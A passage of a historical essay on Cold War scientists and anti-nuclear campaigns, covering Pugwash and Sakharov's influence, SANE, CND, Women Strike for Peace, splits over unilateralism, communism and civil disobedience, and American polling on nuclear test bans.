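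The clearest case of a Pugwash idea reaching heads of government is the "black box". At the London conference in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists jointly proposed putting sealed, automatic earthquake recorders on each other's territory, which would reduce the need for foreign inspectors. That December Khrushchev offered Kennedy three such stations, along with two or three inspections a year. The Americans wanted more inspections, and the talks stalled over the number. The black boxes were meant for a comprehensive test ban, which the governments did not sign. For the treaty they did sign, the record supports at most Wiesner's more modest point that he learned from the meetings what the other side might accept.

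Even private contact between scientists had its dangers. Soviet scientists assured Wiesner in Moscow in late 1960 that their government wanted a ban, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. When the Senate debated the treaty in 1963, conservative senators cited this and said the scientists had lied. It is just as likely that the scientists did not know what their government would do, which would still be a serious weakness in a private channel.

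The connection with the White House ended soon after Kennedy's death. Dodd had published a report in 1961 that portrayed the American participants as dupes of Soviet propaganda, and in 1964 Lyndon Johnson, fearing similar attacks, refused to send the conference the customary presidential greeting. After that year's meeting criticised a plan for a shared NATO nuclear force, the State Department complained that Pugwash was serving Soviet propaganda. Pugwash also had to worry about Western manipulation. In 1963 the British Foreign Office asked whether the Americans planned to plant official views at the next conference.

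### Sakharov inside the Soviet state

Soviet scientists could hardly petition the public, but some had good access to their leaders. In 1958 Andrei Sakharov, a principal designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, published a paper on the radioactive carbon that nuclear explosions create in the atmosphere. This carbon has a half-life of more than 5,000 years, and he estimated that each megaton exploded would eventually claim about 10,000 victims. Soviet officials were content for the paper to be published because their government had just announced a halt to its own tests and was condemning American ones.

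When Moscow prepared to resume testing that autumn, Sakharov persuaded Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the weapons programme, to fly to Khrushchev's holiday residence and argue against it, but Khrushchev refused to call off the tests. At a 1961 meeting with the programme's leaders, Sakharov told Khrushchev that most of the powerful tests then planned were unnecessary. By Sakharov's account, Khrushchev answered that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. In 1962 Sakharov tried and failed to stop one of two nearly identical tests by rival laboratories.

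Sakharov believed that he had once influenced Soviet policy on nuclear testing. In 1962 he reminded the minister in charge of the weapons programme of the idea of banning all but underground tests, and the minister promised to pass it on. The United States and Britain were openly proposing the same thing, so Khrushchev did not need to hear it from Sakharov. Hardly any Pugwash participants had as much standing with their own governments as Sakharov, and his experience suggests that leaders who wanted a scientist's weapons did not feel obliged to take the scientist's advice about using them.

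### Did scientists get a hearing by asking for less?

Rubinson thinks American scientists narrowed what they asked for in exchange for access to government. *Redefining Science* (Rubinson, 2016) describes how the government redefined science as a purely technical activity that strengthened national security. Scientists who worked within that definition could advise presidents, while those who opposed nuclear weapons on moral grounds lost their influence. Rubinson's earlier dissertation, *Containing science*, sets out the government's tactics, which led to what he calls "the consistent defeat of scientists' dissent". Officials questioned the loyalty of some moral critics and answered technical critics by promoting equally qualified experts who favoured the bomb.

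Wiesner's 1958 report is good evidence for this view. He told the advisory committee that "no amount of Soviet testing would reduce the value of the American weapons". He recommended a test ban on the grounds that the American arsenal would remain as useful as before, a very different argument from that of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. When Johnson's science adviser listed the committee's accomplishments in 1968, the largest number were in military technology.

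It is less clear that the scientists gave anything up. Kistiakowsky had directed the explosives work for the first atomic bombs, and scientists like him may never have wanted more than arms control. If so, the government chose moderate advisers rather than persuading radical ones to moderate their views. Either way, disarmament would have had no advocate in the White House.

Pauling's case also complicates the argument. In 1957 his immediate demand was a test ban, which Wiesner recommended in private a year later, but Pauling was still subpoenaed. Unlike Wiesner, he argued from the harm to unborn children and organised thousands of people in public. He had also associated with people on the left for years. A more modest demand was not enough to win a hearing unless a scientist also argued from American security and stayed out of the newspapers.

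### The case for later treaties

Defenders of Pugwash reply that its main effect came later, in the 1972 treaty that restricted defences against ballistic missiles. American scientists had argued that such defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's shield. Soviet leaders at first saw no reason to limit a weapon that only protected people. Scientists made the American case to their Soviet counterparts at Pugwash meetings in the mid-1960s and in a smaller Soviet-American study group that developed alongside them, and by 1972 Soviet leaders had accepted it. Mikhail Millionshchikov, vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and co-organiser of the study group, drafted a report to the academy that year crediting the treaty to these informal talks. He was praising his own project, but the report was internal and the timing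 is consistent with his claim.

Claims for the scientists' influence extend to the end of the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views on nuclear weapons. Karnofsky (2019), writing for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, finds the evidence of influence fairly strong and the cost strikingly low, since the American group had an income of only $21,000 in 1964. He was summarising a literature review by Rubinson, however, and acknowledges that he had not examined a detailed case. Rubinson's verdict of "consistent defeat" is compatible with these successes if defeat means failing to get rid of the weapons. When the American and Soviet governments signed the 1972 treaty, each was on its way to 10,000 warheads on long-range missiles.

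The physicist Zia Mian argues in *Out of the Nuclear Shadow* (Mian, 2015) that scientists have largely succeeded in teaching the world about nuclear danger, but that disarmament depends on an insistent public. The American dispute over missile defence supports his argument on a smaller scale, because scientists' private advice was not enough to stop the system. In 1967 President Johnson's science advisers told him that the Soviet Union could easily defeat it and would respond by building more missiles, but he approved it anyway. The Pentagon then chose sites for the nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of Boston, Chicago and other cities, and residents protested. Two government advisers, Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe, published the technical objections in *Scientific American*, where members of Congress with angry constituents could read them. In 1969 the Senate approved money for the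 first two sites only on the vice president's casting vote, and the Nixon administration decided to trade the system away in negotiations with Moscow.

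## Who marched, how did they protest, and what split them?

The residents who protested against missiles in their suburbs in the late 1960s used methods that other campaigners had tried a decade earlier. Between 1957 and 1962, people who mostly had no scientific training bought newspaper advertisements, marched for days, sat down at missile bases, sailed towards hydrogen bomb tests and went on strike from housework. They quarrelled about whether Britain should disarm alone, whether communists were welcome and whether to break the law.

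### Advertisements and marches

SANE introduced itself to Americans on 15 November 1957 with a full-page advertisement in the New York Times headlined "We Are Facing a Danger Unlike Any Danger That Has Ever Existed". According to The Harvard Crimson's *Professors Request End of Arms Race* (1957), 48 people signed it, including the theologian Paul Tillich, the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin and the geologist Kirtley Mather. They called for an immediate end to nuclear explosions and for United Nations control of outer space. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, six weeks earlier.

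Famous signers publicised the cause and also protected it, since an American who criticised nuclear tests in 1957 could expect questions about his loyalty. SANE's New York branch, the Greater New York Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, chose its officers for similar reasons. Its printed list includes a vice president of the film company United Artists, a vice president of the publisher Harper & Brothers, a city councilman, several clergymen and an official of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People. SANE's founders had planned a short educational campaign, but readers of the advertisement wrote in asking what they could do, and local groups formed. By the summer of 1958 SANE had about 130 chapters, according to the encyclopedia entry *National Committee For a Sane Nuclear Policy*.

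SANE ran more advertisements. One in the spring of 1958 showed a mushroom cloud, warned that thousands of babies would be born malformed, and asked readers to write to President Eisenhower, their congressmen and newspaper editors to get that summer's Pacific tests postponed. Time's *How Sane the SANE?* covered it sceptically. In April 1958 SANE also joined older pacifist groups in walks to the United Nations from New Haven, Philadelphia and Long Island.

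In Britain the novelist J. B. Priestley prompted the campaign with an article in the New Statesman, a left-wing weekly, in November 1957. He proposed that Britain, having shown the world it had the hydrogen bomb, should announce that it was giving it up. So many readers wrote in support that the magazine's editor, Kingsley Martin, called a meeting that led to CND. Canon John Collins of St Paul's Cathedral became chairman and Bertrand Russell president. About 5,000 people came to the first public meeting in February 1958. The founders imagined a campaign by eminent people to win over the Labour Party, which many expected to win the next election. They did not have a mass movement in mind, so CND had no formal membership until 1966.

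The Direct Action Committee Against Nuclear War, a small pacifist group, planned the march that made CND famous, a four-day, 52-mile walk from London to the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston at Easter 1958. CND's leaders backed it after some hesitation. The organisers expected about 300 people. By CND's own account, around 4,000 set out and 8,000 gathered at Aldermaston on the last day. John Cox, who later chaired CND, attributed the turnout partly to the British Peace Committee, a communist-influenced body that had urged its local groups to support the new campaign.

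From 1959 CND ran the march itself and reversed the route to finish in central London. Estimates of its size vary widely. Spartacus Educational's *Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND)* quotes the writer Trevor Beeson, who gives between 7,000 and 20,000 marchers, while other accounts give 60,000 for 1959 and 150,000 for both 1961 and 1962. The larger figures probably include everyone who came to the final rally, since few people could spend four days marching.

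The marches were also fun, which the founders had not planned either. Jazz bands and guitarists played along the route, and according to one description on a CND page, this "wild public festival spirit" spread the campaign's symbol to jazz clubs and secondary schools. Gerald Holtom had designed the symbol for the first march by combining the semaphore signals for N and D, for nuclear disarmament. It soon became a general sign for peace.

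Other countries copied the Easter march. *Where to from Aldermaston?* (Martin, 1962) reported 30,000 marchers in Copenhagen, about a dozen marches in the United States, and others in Canada, Italy, West Germany, Holland, Norway and New Zealand. The British marchers in 1962 held a silent demonstration in Grosvenor Square, outside the American embassy, because the United States was about to resume testing in the atmosphere.

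### Into the test zones

The Direct Action Committee grew out of an attempt to obstruct a nuclear test. In 1957 Harold Steele, a British Quaker, set out to sail into the zone around Christmas Island in the Pacific where Britain was testing its hydrogen bomb. He reached Japan but could not find a boat. His supporters formed the committee, and in December 1958 its members walked onto a base being built in Norfolk for American Thor missiles and sat down to obstruct the work. A year later the committee helped to send an international team, including the American civil rights organiser Bayard Rustin, from Ghana towards the French test site in the Sahara. French colonial officials stopped them at the border of what is now Burkina Faso.

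American pacifists had more success with protest voyages. In February 1958 Albert Bigelow, who had commanded a navy ship in the Second World War and later became a Quaker, and three companions sailed a ketch called the *Golden Rule* from California toward the American test site at Eniwetok. While they were at sea, the Atomic Energy Commission issued a rule forbidding Americans to enter the test zone. The Coast Guard stopped the boat twice off Honolulu, and a judge sent the crew to jail for 60 days.

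Earle Reynolds was in Honolulu at the time, sailing round the world with his family on a yacht they had built in Japan. He was an anthropologist who had spent three years studying how radiation affected the growth of children in Hiroshima, on a project funded by the Atomic Energy Commission. After attending the trial he sailed about 65 miles into the zone, where the Coast Guard arrested him. An appeal court overturned his conviction in 1960 because the commission had not made its rule properly.

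None of these voyages delayed an explosion, and the United States completed its 1958 Pacific series as planned. Reynolds's appeal was their one formal victory. But the voyages did give newspapers a simple story with a named hero, which estimates of fallout could not provide. In 1971 a group of Canadians and Americans copied the *Golden Rule* by sailing towards an American underground test in Alaska, and their committee became Greenpeace.

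### The strike of 1 November 1961

Women Strike for Peace began at a small meeting on 22 September 1961, just after the test moratorium ended, in the Washington home of children's book illustrator Dagmar Wilson. Many of the women belonged to SANE and thought its male leaders were slow and its structure was top-heavy. They called a one-day strike through telephone trees and chain letters, and less than six weeks later women left their homes and jobs to demonstrate in about 60 cities. Their slogan was "End the Arms Race—Not the Human Race".

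Almost every account gives the number of women who took part as 50,000, a figure that came from the organisers. A note in Robinson's *The Power of Women Strike for Peace* (2021) points out that Amy Swerdlow, a member of the group who became its historian, wrote that the figure "became part of the founding legend" and that she could not verify it. In 1984 the group itself put the number at 100,000, according to the Jewish Women's Archive's *Women Strike for Peace* (2011).

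Local counts make 50,000 hard to believe, because it means an average of more than 800 women in each city. New Histories cites a New York Times headline that reported 300 protesters in New York. The House Un-American Activities Committee's *Communist Activities in the Peace Movement* (1963), a transcript of hearings on the group, refers to newspaper reports of about 2,000 outside the United Nations. Washington, where the organisers lived, had perhaps 1,500. If New York, the country's largest city, produced between 300 and 2,000 women, smaller cities are unlikely to have made up the difference. Several thousand strikers is a safer estimate, and still a remarkable result for six weeks of telephoning.

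The women wore hats and white gloves to their protests and brought their children. They concentrated on contaminated milk, under the slogan "Pure Milk Not Poison", and in one campaign they asked families to threaten to cancel their deliveries unless the dairies dealt with the contamination. Some of the women rented a fallout shelter, parked it in a shopping centre and handed out leaflets from it. In January 1962 nearly 1,500 women took a train from New York to picket the White House, and in April the group sent about 50 delegates to the disarmament talks in Geneva.

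### Who took part

More than 61 per cent of the women were housewives, and most still had children at home, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Next Time, Listen to Mother*. They were mainly white, educated and middle-class. Some were less new to politics than they looked in their white gloves. They had been union activists or communist sympathisers in the 1930s and 1940s before they stopped to raise families.

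The best-known study of the British campaigners is the sociologist Frank Parkin's *Middle Class Radicalism* (1968). Parkin sent questionnaires to several hundred CND supporters in 42 branches and studied those under 25 separately. Most of his respondents came from well-educated middle-class families, and only 44 were workers. About three-quarters of CND's supporters voted Labour. They also tended to be active in other groups, so they were not isolated people looking for somewhere to belong.

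Parkin's explanation for their commitment was more controversial than his figures. *Cycles of Protest in the Post-War British Peace Movement* (Morrison, 1986) summarises his argument that joining CND was often "a capsule statement" of a person's views on many unrelated subjects, and that supporters cared more about the means than the ends. For the young, the bomb stood for the moral and political failure of their elders. Parkin called this "expressive" politics, as opposed to the "instrumental" kind that tries to get something done. He thought CND survived its defeats because it gave radicals somewhere to gather, whether or not it changed the government's weapons policy.

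Sedgwick (1968), in *They're Talking About Me*, disputed this. He was a socialist who had marched and sat down on pavements with CND, and he took the book personally, as his title shows, but he also had better reasons to object. Parkin gathered his answers in 1965 and 1966, when the movement was "hardly more than a rump". People who had joined to get rid of the bomb and given up when that failed were missing from his survey, so it would have found many members who valued protest for its own sake even if most marchers in 1960 had not. Sedgwick also thought the answers looked like those of ordinary centre-left political activists. Middle-class and working-class respondents agreed, for example, on nationalising major industries and raising unemployment benefit, and had more in common with each other than with their neighbours. He noticed in the chapter on young supporters that their commitment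 to CND seemed to have come before any wider political views, which counts against the idea that they joined to express such views.

The finding about class is better supported. The socialist writer Nigel Harris cited a small survey of the 1959 march, taken near the movement's height, which also showed a heavily middle-class campaign. Sociologists argued about motives for decades. In *In Their Own Words*, Anderson (1989) reviewed yet another book that set out to refute Parkin, and took it as a sign of how much the original had hurt.

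This social base gave the movement skills and confidence. Its members could write to newspapers, interview a congressman or hire a hall, and reporters found it hard to present a vicar or a doctor's wife as a revolutionary. But members mostly persuaded people like themselves. Many of the British marchers were teenagers or students too young to vote, since the voting age was 21. To influence a government, CND needed the support of the Labour Party, and within the party it needed the trade unions.

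### Should Britain disarm alone?

Labour decided its policy at an annual conference where each trade union cast the votes of all its members as a single block. In 1957 the conference rejected unilateral disarmament by 5,836,000 votes to 781,000, according to the journal International Socialism. Aneurin Bevan, the hero of the party's left, had argued against it, saying it would send a British foreign secretary "naked into the conference chamber".

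Unilateralists answered that Britain's bomb added nothing to Western defence, made the country a target and encouraged other countries to build their own. Some also thought disarmament could give Britain a new kind of greatness to replace the empire. Morrison quotes the novelist Vera Brittain, who wrote in 1955 that Britain could no longer be a great power but had the chance to show "great moral leadership". This argument depended on other governments caring what Britain did, and there was little sign that they did. France, for example, had its own reasons for wanting a bomb.

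Hugh Gaitskell, the Labour leader, thought the unilateralists were avoiding a choice. In his view, if Britain gave up its bomb on moral grounds, it could hardly keep relying on American ones for protection, so it would have to leave NATO. If it stayed, renouncing the bomb would be only a gesture. CND came to accept the first half of this argument and called for Britain to leave NATO, which made its policy more consistent but harder to win support for.

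Events helped the unilateralists in 1960. In April the Conservative government cancelled Blue Streak, the missile that was to have carried the British warhead, so Britain's supposedly independent deterrent would have to rely on an American missile. Frank Cousins, the leader of the transport workers, Britain's largest union, was already a unilateralist, and other big unions joined him during the year. In October, at Scarborough, the Labour conference voted for unilateral disarmament by roughly 3.3 million to 2.9 million. Before the vote, Gaitskell told the delegates that he and his allies would "fight and fight and fight again" to save the party.

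Most Labour members of parliament ignored the party conference's unilateralist resolution, and when Harold Wilson stood against Gaitskell for the leadership a month after it passed, he lost by 166 votes to 81. Gaitskell's supporters formed the Campaign for Democratic Socialism, which worked through union branches and local parties to get the decision reversed. The engineers, shopworkers and railwaymen changed sides, and in October 1961, at Blackpool, the conference rejected unilateralism by about 4.3 million votes to 1.9 million.

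The unilateralist share of the Labour conference vote rose from 12 per cent in 1957 to 53 per cent in 1960, then fell to about 31 per cent in 1961. The block vote magnified the swings, because a few hundred delegates at a union's own conference could switch hundreds of thousands of votes. Polls never found a majority of the public in favour of Britain disarming alone, and CND had won the unions' votes without converting most of their members. Labour was also in opposition throughout, so the 1960 resolution did not change British defence policy. A survey of 36 local Labour parties in the winter of 1962–63, which Sedgwick reviewed alongside Parkin's book, found no parliamentary candidate in a safe or marginal seat who rejected the leadership's defence policy.

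Labour members had also come to use the defence debate to fight over Gaitskell. Morrison, following Parkin, writes that a member's view of the bomb clearly indicated his view of the leader. After Gaitskell died suddenly in January 1963 and Wilson, whom the left supported, succeeded him, many Labour unilateralists lost interest in the subject.

### Were communists welcome?

American campaigners avoided the argument over unilateral disarmament because they rarely proposed it. They faced a more dangerous argument about the communists who had joined some local groups.

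SANE booked Madison Square Garden in New York for a large rally on 19 May 1960. Six days before it, the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, which would soon pursue Linus Pauling over his petition, summoned the rally's main organiser, Henry Abrams, to a hearing. The title of the published record, *Communist Infiltration in the Nuclear Test Ban Movement* (1960), reflects Senator Thomas Dodd's view that communists had infiltrated the movement. Abrams refused to say whether he was a communist. Norman Cousins, SANE's co-chairman, asked him the same question privately, got no answer and dismissed him.

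The rally went ahead and filled most of the hall. Dodd then called on SANE to expel its communists. SANE's national board resolved that communists were not welcome as members and made the New York chapters apply for new charters, which let the leadership decide which ones to readmit.

Both sides had a serious case. Dodd argued that communists always acted on party orders, so it mattered who ran a campaign even if its aims were respectable. *The Case of Dr. Pauling*, a defence of the inquiry into Pauling's petition, makes the same argument but concedes that many sincere Americans shared Pauling's views on testing. Cousins thought that SANE's influence depended on its good name, and that it could not criticise both superpowers' tests while some of its organisers excused Soviet ones. His critics in SANE replied that an organisation for free debate should not question people about their beliefs,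 least of all because a senator who opposed a test ban had told it to. Robert Gilmore, a Quaker on the New York committee, resigned in protest.

The purge hurt SANE most in New York, its strongest city, where it lost perhaps half its chapters. *Communism and Anticommunism* (Falzone, 2012) describes members leaving for more radical groups such as the Student Peace Union, angry that the national leaders would not stand up to Dodd. But the purge preserved SANE's respectability. Cousins was still welcome at the White House, and in 1962 and 1963 he carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev, which the leader of an organisation under suspicion could hardly have done.

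Women Strike for Peace took the opposite approach, adopting a statement in 1962 that welcomed women of all races, creeds and political persuasions. According to Robinson, its founders had chosen a "non-organization" with no dues or membership list so that investigators would have nothing to seize. The House Un-American Activities Committee summoned its leaders anyway in December 1962. The women announced the subpoenas to the press before the committee could, and members from around the country volunteered to testify. They filled the hearing room, many with babies, and gave the witnesses flowers.

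The committee had some grounds for suspicion. Its first witness, a lawyer named Richard Flink, described how two Soviet employees of the United Nations had offered to fund his campaign for the New York legislature if he would talk about disarmament and nuclear testing. Flink had been reporting to the FBI and had nothing to do with Women Strike for Peace. But the Communist Party had publicly told its members to infiltrate peace groups, and the chairman used this and Flink's story as background to the questions that followed. Blanche Posner, a retired teacher who ran the New York office, told the committee that mothers had joined the movement because they saw strontium-90 and iodine-131 in the breakfast milk. She and several other women refused to say whether they had ever been communists.

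Dagmar Wilson, whom the committee did not suspect of communist sympathies, testified last. The committee's lawyer tried to show that the New York branch controlled the movement, and she repeatedly told him that "nobody is controlled by anybody". This was not entirely accurate, since the New York women had written their own structural plan and kept a file of 6,000 names, and Wilson admitted that the plan went against the group's principles. When he asked whether she would act to keep communists out of leadership positions, she said "Certainly not." He also asked about Nazis and fascists. Reporters and the committee's own staff remembered her answering "If only we could get them on our side," but according to the official transcript she said that she did not think the group could get them.

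Women Strike for Peace had no formal chapters that could leave over communism. Press coverage of Wilson's testimony was mostly favorable, but the New York Times headline cited in New Histories mentioned both the applause and laughter at her answers and possible aid to her group from Nazis and "Reds". Cousins had feared that association. In 1964 the committee called Wilson to a closed hearing about her part in getting an American visa for Kaoru Yasui, the lawyer who had run the Suginami petition and by then led the Japanese movement. She refused to testify in secret, and a court convicted her of contempt of Congress, but an appeal court cleared her.

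Women Strike for Peace had advantages that SANE lacked in 1960. It had no treasury or national board to protect, its witnesses were mothers, and by 1962 the committee had lost much of its power to frighten people. The two episodes are therefore not a fair test of defiance against compliance. SANE's experience does show that a purge could drive out many active members who were not communists, and that Dodd did not leave the movement alone even after the purge.

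CND never purged Communists. The British Communist Party at first kept its distance, because it preferred a test ban, which was Soviet policy, and disliked CND's criticism of Soviet bombs. It changed its mind in 1960. Morrison credits Communist Party members with bringing in experienced, tireless organisers, and judges that CND was strong enough at the time to resist a takeover.

In Japan the same problem split the movement. The Suginami petitioners had avoided party politics, but in 1960 Gensuikyo opposed the revised security treaty between Japan and the United States. Conservatives and then moderate socialists left to set up their own groups. In August 1961 Gensuikyo's annual world conference declared that the first government to resume testing would be the enemy of peace, and within weeks the Soviet Union became the first to do so.

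Japanese communists, who were powerful in Gensuikyo, argued that Soviet weapons defended peace against American imperialism, so Soviet tests were regrettable but different in kind from American ones. The Socialist Party and the large union federation Sohyo wanted Gensuikyo to oppose tests by "any country". Their position was simpler and closer to the original petition, and survivors of Hiroshima could point out that fallout is harmful whichever country tests the bomb. A Soviet test during the August 1962 conference brought the dispute into the open, and the socialists walked out when the conference would not protest to Moscow. The next year the two sides also disagreed over the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the communists opposed. In 1965 the socialists and their unions founded Gensuikin.

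The movement now had three rival national bodies, and the two largest held separate conferences every August. In 1964 the survivors' association in Hiroshima prefecture also split in two, and both halves kept the same name.

### Breaking the law

Bertrand Russell, then 88, resigned as president of CND in October 1960, the month of its victory at Scarborough, and helped to launch the Committee of 100. The name referred to a plan for a hundred well-known people to publicly back each illegal demonstration, so that the police would have to arrest all of them or nobody.

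Russell argued that newspapers were losing interest in orderly marches and that the danger of war was too close to wait for the next election. He also thought that if enough people sat in the roads, it might become impractical to run the bases. Collins and most of CND's executive believed that they had to win over Labour voters and politicians, who would not listen to people who broke the law. Some of the bitterness was personal, since Russell and Collins had come to dislike each other. Trotskyist groups complained that civil disobedience reflected a middle-class idea of protest as a matter of individual conscience and would put off workers.

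The new committee grew quickly. About 4,000 people sat down outside the Ministry of Defence in February 1961, and the police left them alone. In April the police arrested more than 800 at a sit-down near Parliament. In September magistrates jailed Russell for a week for inciting people to join the next demonstration, in Trafalgar Square. The authorities then banned it, but about 12,000 people came anyway, and the police arrested more than 1,300.

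That was the committee's peak. In December it tried to occupy several air bases at once, including the American one at Wethersfield in Essex. About 5,000 people turned up, far fewer than it needed, and flights from the bases continued. The government charged six organisers under the Official Secrets Act, a law meant for spies. Five were sentenced to 18 months in prison and the sixth to a year. Most people who sat down in a London square had received only a small fine, and few were willing to risk prison.

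Collins's fear that lawbreaking would ruin the legal campaign is harder to confirm. The Easter marches of 1961 and 1962 were the largest, and many people went on both legal and illegal demonstrations. The damage was mostly inside the campaign. Beeson blames the breakaway for "dissension, indiscipline, and violence in CND", and Collins, tired of supporters who found him too cautious, resigned in 1964.

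A small anonymous group calling itself Spies for Peace carried out the most effective illegal protest of the period. Just before Easter 1963 it posted several thousand copies of a pamphlet that revealed a network of secret bunkers from which officials would govern Britain after a nuclear war. Hundreds of marchers left the Aldermaston route, against the wishes of CND's leaders, to picket the bunker near Reading. The police never found out who wrote the pamphlet.

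## What did the public think about nuclear tests?

Polls are a better guide to what Americans wanted than the crowd at Madison Square Garden, because even the biggest marches involved a small share of the population. Surveys suggest that fewer than one American in ten has ever joined a mass demonstration. American pollsters asked about nuclear tests dozens of times between 1946 and 1963. The political scientist Thomas Graham reviewed the results in his 1989 MIT dissertation, using 42 national polls, 18 state polls and one poll of prominent people.

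Graham's main finding is that most Americans, unlike the campaigners, separated the question of whether the United States should go on testing from the question of whether it and the Soviet Union should agree to stop together. Support for continued American tests averaged 60 per cent, with 28 per cent opposed, and support for an agreement that also bound the Soviet Union averaged 67 per cent. The two groups of supporters overlapped heavily.

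This is quite different from the usual picture of the period. In his essay *From Activism to Apathy*, the historian Paul Boyer writes that "a full-blown fallout scare pervaded the nation." Graham accepts that fallout dominated the public argument about testing, but he thinks historians have inferred the mood of the country from rallies, editorials and campaign groups, which involved a small minority.

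### How half the public held both views

The best evidence comes from two questions that the National Opinion Research Center (NORC), a survey organisation in Chicago, asked a national sample in March 1955. Interviewers first asked whether the United States should continue its hydrogen bomb tests or stop them now. Eighty per cent said continue and 15 per cent said stop. Interviewers then asked only those who said continue whether it would be a good idea for all countries, including Russia, to sign an agreement to end the tests, and 62 per cent of them thought it would.

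Graham assumes that the 15 per cent who wanted to stop at once would also have welcomed an agreement, which seems safe. Total support for a mutual ban was then

15 + (0.62 × 80) = 15 + 49.6 ≈ 65 per cent.

Half the public therefore wanted American tests to continue but would have accepted a halt if every country stopped. Only 27 per cent wanted to go on testing whatever the Russians did. NORC repeated both questions in early 1956 with much the same result. Taken alone, the answers to the first question, about continuing American tests, suggested that the campaigners were losing by five to one, but about two-thirds of the public agreed with them about a treaty.

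Distrust of the Soviet Union explains most of the difference. In April 1957, 87 per cent of people in the Minnesota Poll, which covered only that state, thought the Russians would not stop testing if the United States did. Distrust also raises a doubt about the 65 per cent, because NORC asked people whether they liked the idea of an agreement and did not mention inspectors or cheating. In July 1957, 80 per cent of Minnesotans thought the Russians would break even a supervised agreement, and in September 1958 two-thirds expected the coming test-ban talks to fail. When Gallup asked in April 1954 about a ban on nuclear weapons themselves, 69 per cent wanted to keep negotiating but to accept nothing without strict inspection. The polls therefore show broad approval of a mutual ban in principle, but not how many Americans would have accepted fewer inspections to get one, which was the choice their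 negotiators faced in Geneva.

### What changed when the wording changed

*Public Support for a Test Ban*, a chart later circulated by the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, puts American approval of a ban at 64 per cent in 1957, 28 per cent in 1958 and 61 per cent in 1963. The chart probably combines answers to two different Gallup questions, since a third of the country is unlikely to have changed its mind and then changed it back. In April 1957 Gallup asked whether the United States should stop testing if all other nations, including Russia, agreed to stop. In April 1958 it asked only whether the United States should stop.

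The table gives other results from the polls Graham collected. Gallup and NORC used national samples, while the Minnesota and Iowa polls each covered one state.

| Date | Poll | Question, in brief | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1954 | Gallup, national | Call off the remaining hydrogen bomb tests, or go ahead? | 71% go ahead |
| March 1955 | NORC, national | Continue American hydrogen bomb tests, or stop now? | 80% continue, 15% stop |
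| Spring 1958 | Minnesota | Hold this year's Pacific tests, or cancel them after Russia's proposal that all nations stop? | 62% hold, 24% cancel |
| March 1960 | Minnesota | Is it a good or a poor idea for the United States to start testing again this year? | 28% good, 51% poor |
| September 1961 | Minnesota | Do you approve of the United States testing again after Russia did? | 89% approve |
| November 1961 | Iowa | Should the United States resume tests in the atmosphere? | 55% should, 32% should not |

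The April 1954 poll, taken weeks after the *Lucky Dragon* reached port, found that most Americans had not turned against testing, even as the petition campaign was starting in Japan.

The most striking figures in the table, for March 1960 and September 1961, come from Minnesota alone. The 1960 poll, taken during the moratorium, is the only one in Graham's collection in which a majority opposed American testing. Graham nevertheless treats the 89 per cent who favoured new tests in September 1961 as the view of the American public. A Gallup poll in New York, Chicago and Los Angeles that month also found a majority for new tests, so most Americans probably did favour them, but the size of the national majority is uncertain.

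National and state polls could also disagree. In November 1961, 55 per cent of Iowans wanted to resume tests in the atmosphere, but more people in Gallup's national sample opposed this than supported it. Iowans may have been more hawkish than other Americans, but the polls also asked the question differently. Gallup first reminded people that the United States was already testing underground, and the Iowa pollsters did not. People who had this in mind could oppose tests in the atmosphere without feeling that they were leaving the Russians to test alone.

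The moratorium was especially hard to describe fairly because it rested on no treaty. In November 1959 Gallup called it an agreement between the United States and Russia and asked whether it should continue. In January 1961 the Minnesota Poll told respondents that the United States had stopped testing in the hope of a treaty, but that there was still none. Someone who supported a mutual halt but not a one-sided one could have favoured extending the "agreement" in 1959 and resuming tests in 1961 without changing their mind. When Gallup polled prominent people in 1958, it let them approve of a halt on condition that the Russians gave assurances. Ordinary respondents were seldom offered that choice, though 3 per cent of Minnesotans gave that answer unprompted in spring 1958.

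Graham thinks nearly all the campaigners failed to see this distinction and so argued for the less popular of the two positions. His criticism fits SANE's advertisement in the spring of 1958, whose headline, as Time reported it, was "We must postpone our coming tests". The Minnesota Poll suggests that only about a quarter of the public agreed. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, had run into the same difficulty. But Graham goes too far in criticising the whole movement, because Pauling's petition and most of SANE's programme asked for an international agreement. The campaigners' main aim was popular, but their publicity was mostly about the dangers of fallout and stopping the next American tests.

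### Fallout was well known and seldom decisive

Public knowledge of fallout rose greatly while the movement was trying to inform people about it. When Gallup asked people what the "fallout" of a hydrogen bomb was, 17 per cent answered correctly in March 1955 and 56 per cent in November 1961. Graham calls this the largest increase in public knowledge on any nuclear weapons issue. In April 1957, however, survey researchers at the University of Michigan found that a third of Americans had still not heard of radioactive fallout and that only 27 per cent could state any facts about it. By comparison, surveys from the summer of 1946, within a year of Hiroshima, found that only 2 per cent had not heard of the atomic bomb (Eberhart 2020, a reprint).

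People also became more worried about fallout. In April 1957, 52 per cent of Gallup's sample thought fallout from current tests was a "real danger". Yet in polls from 1958 to 1963, only about 10 to 20 per cent gave fallout as their reason for wanting to stop the tests or sign a ban.

Much of this gap comes from the way pollsters asked for reasons. The Minnesota interviewers in 1958 first asked whether to hold or cancel the Pacific tests, and then asked people why. Of the 24 per cent who wanted to cancel, 44 per cent mentioned fallout or harm to health:

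0.24 × 0.44 ≈ 0.11.

That is about 11 per cent of everyone in the poll. Another 6 per cent of those who wanted to cancel the tests blamed them for bad weather, a common belief at the time. In Iowa in November 1961, 32 per cent opposed new atmospheric tests, and 36 per cent of those opponents, or about 12 per cent of the whole sample, gave fallout as the reason. Many people who feared fallout but feared the Russians more would have supported the tests, and the pollsters would have recorded only their reasons for doing so. The 10 to 20 per cent therefore includes only people whose worry about fallout decided their view, not everyone who was worried.

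Still, worry had surprisingly little connection with opinion about a treaty. Graham reports that 29 per cent of the April 1957 Gallup sample both thought fallout was dangerous and favoured a mutual ban. He puts support for the ban in that poll at 60 per cent or more. If fear of fallout had nothing to do with people's view of the ban, one would expect at least

0.52 × 0.60 ≈ 0.31,

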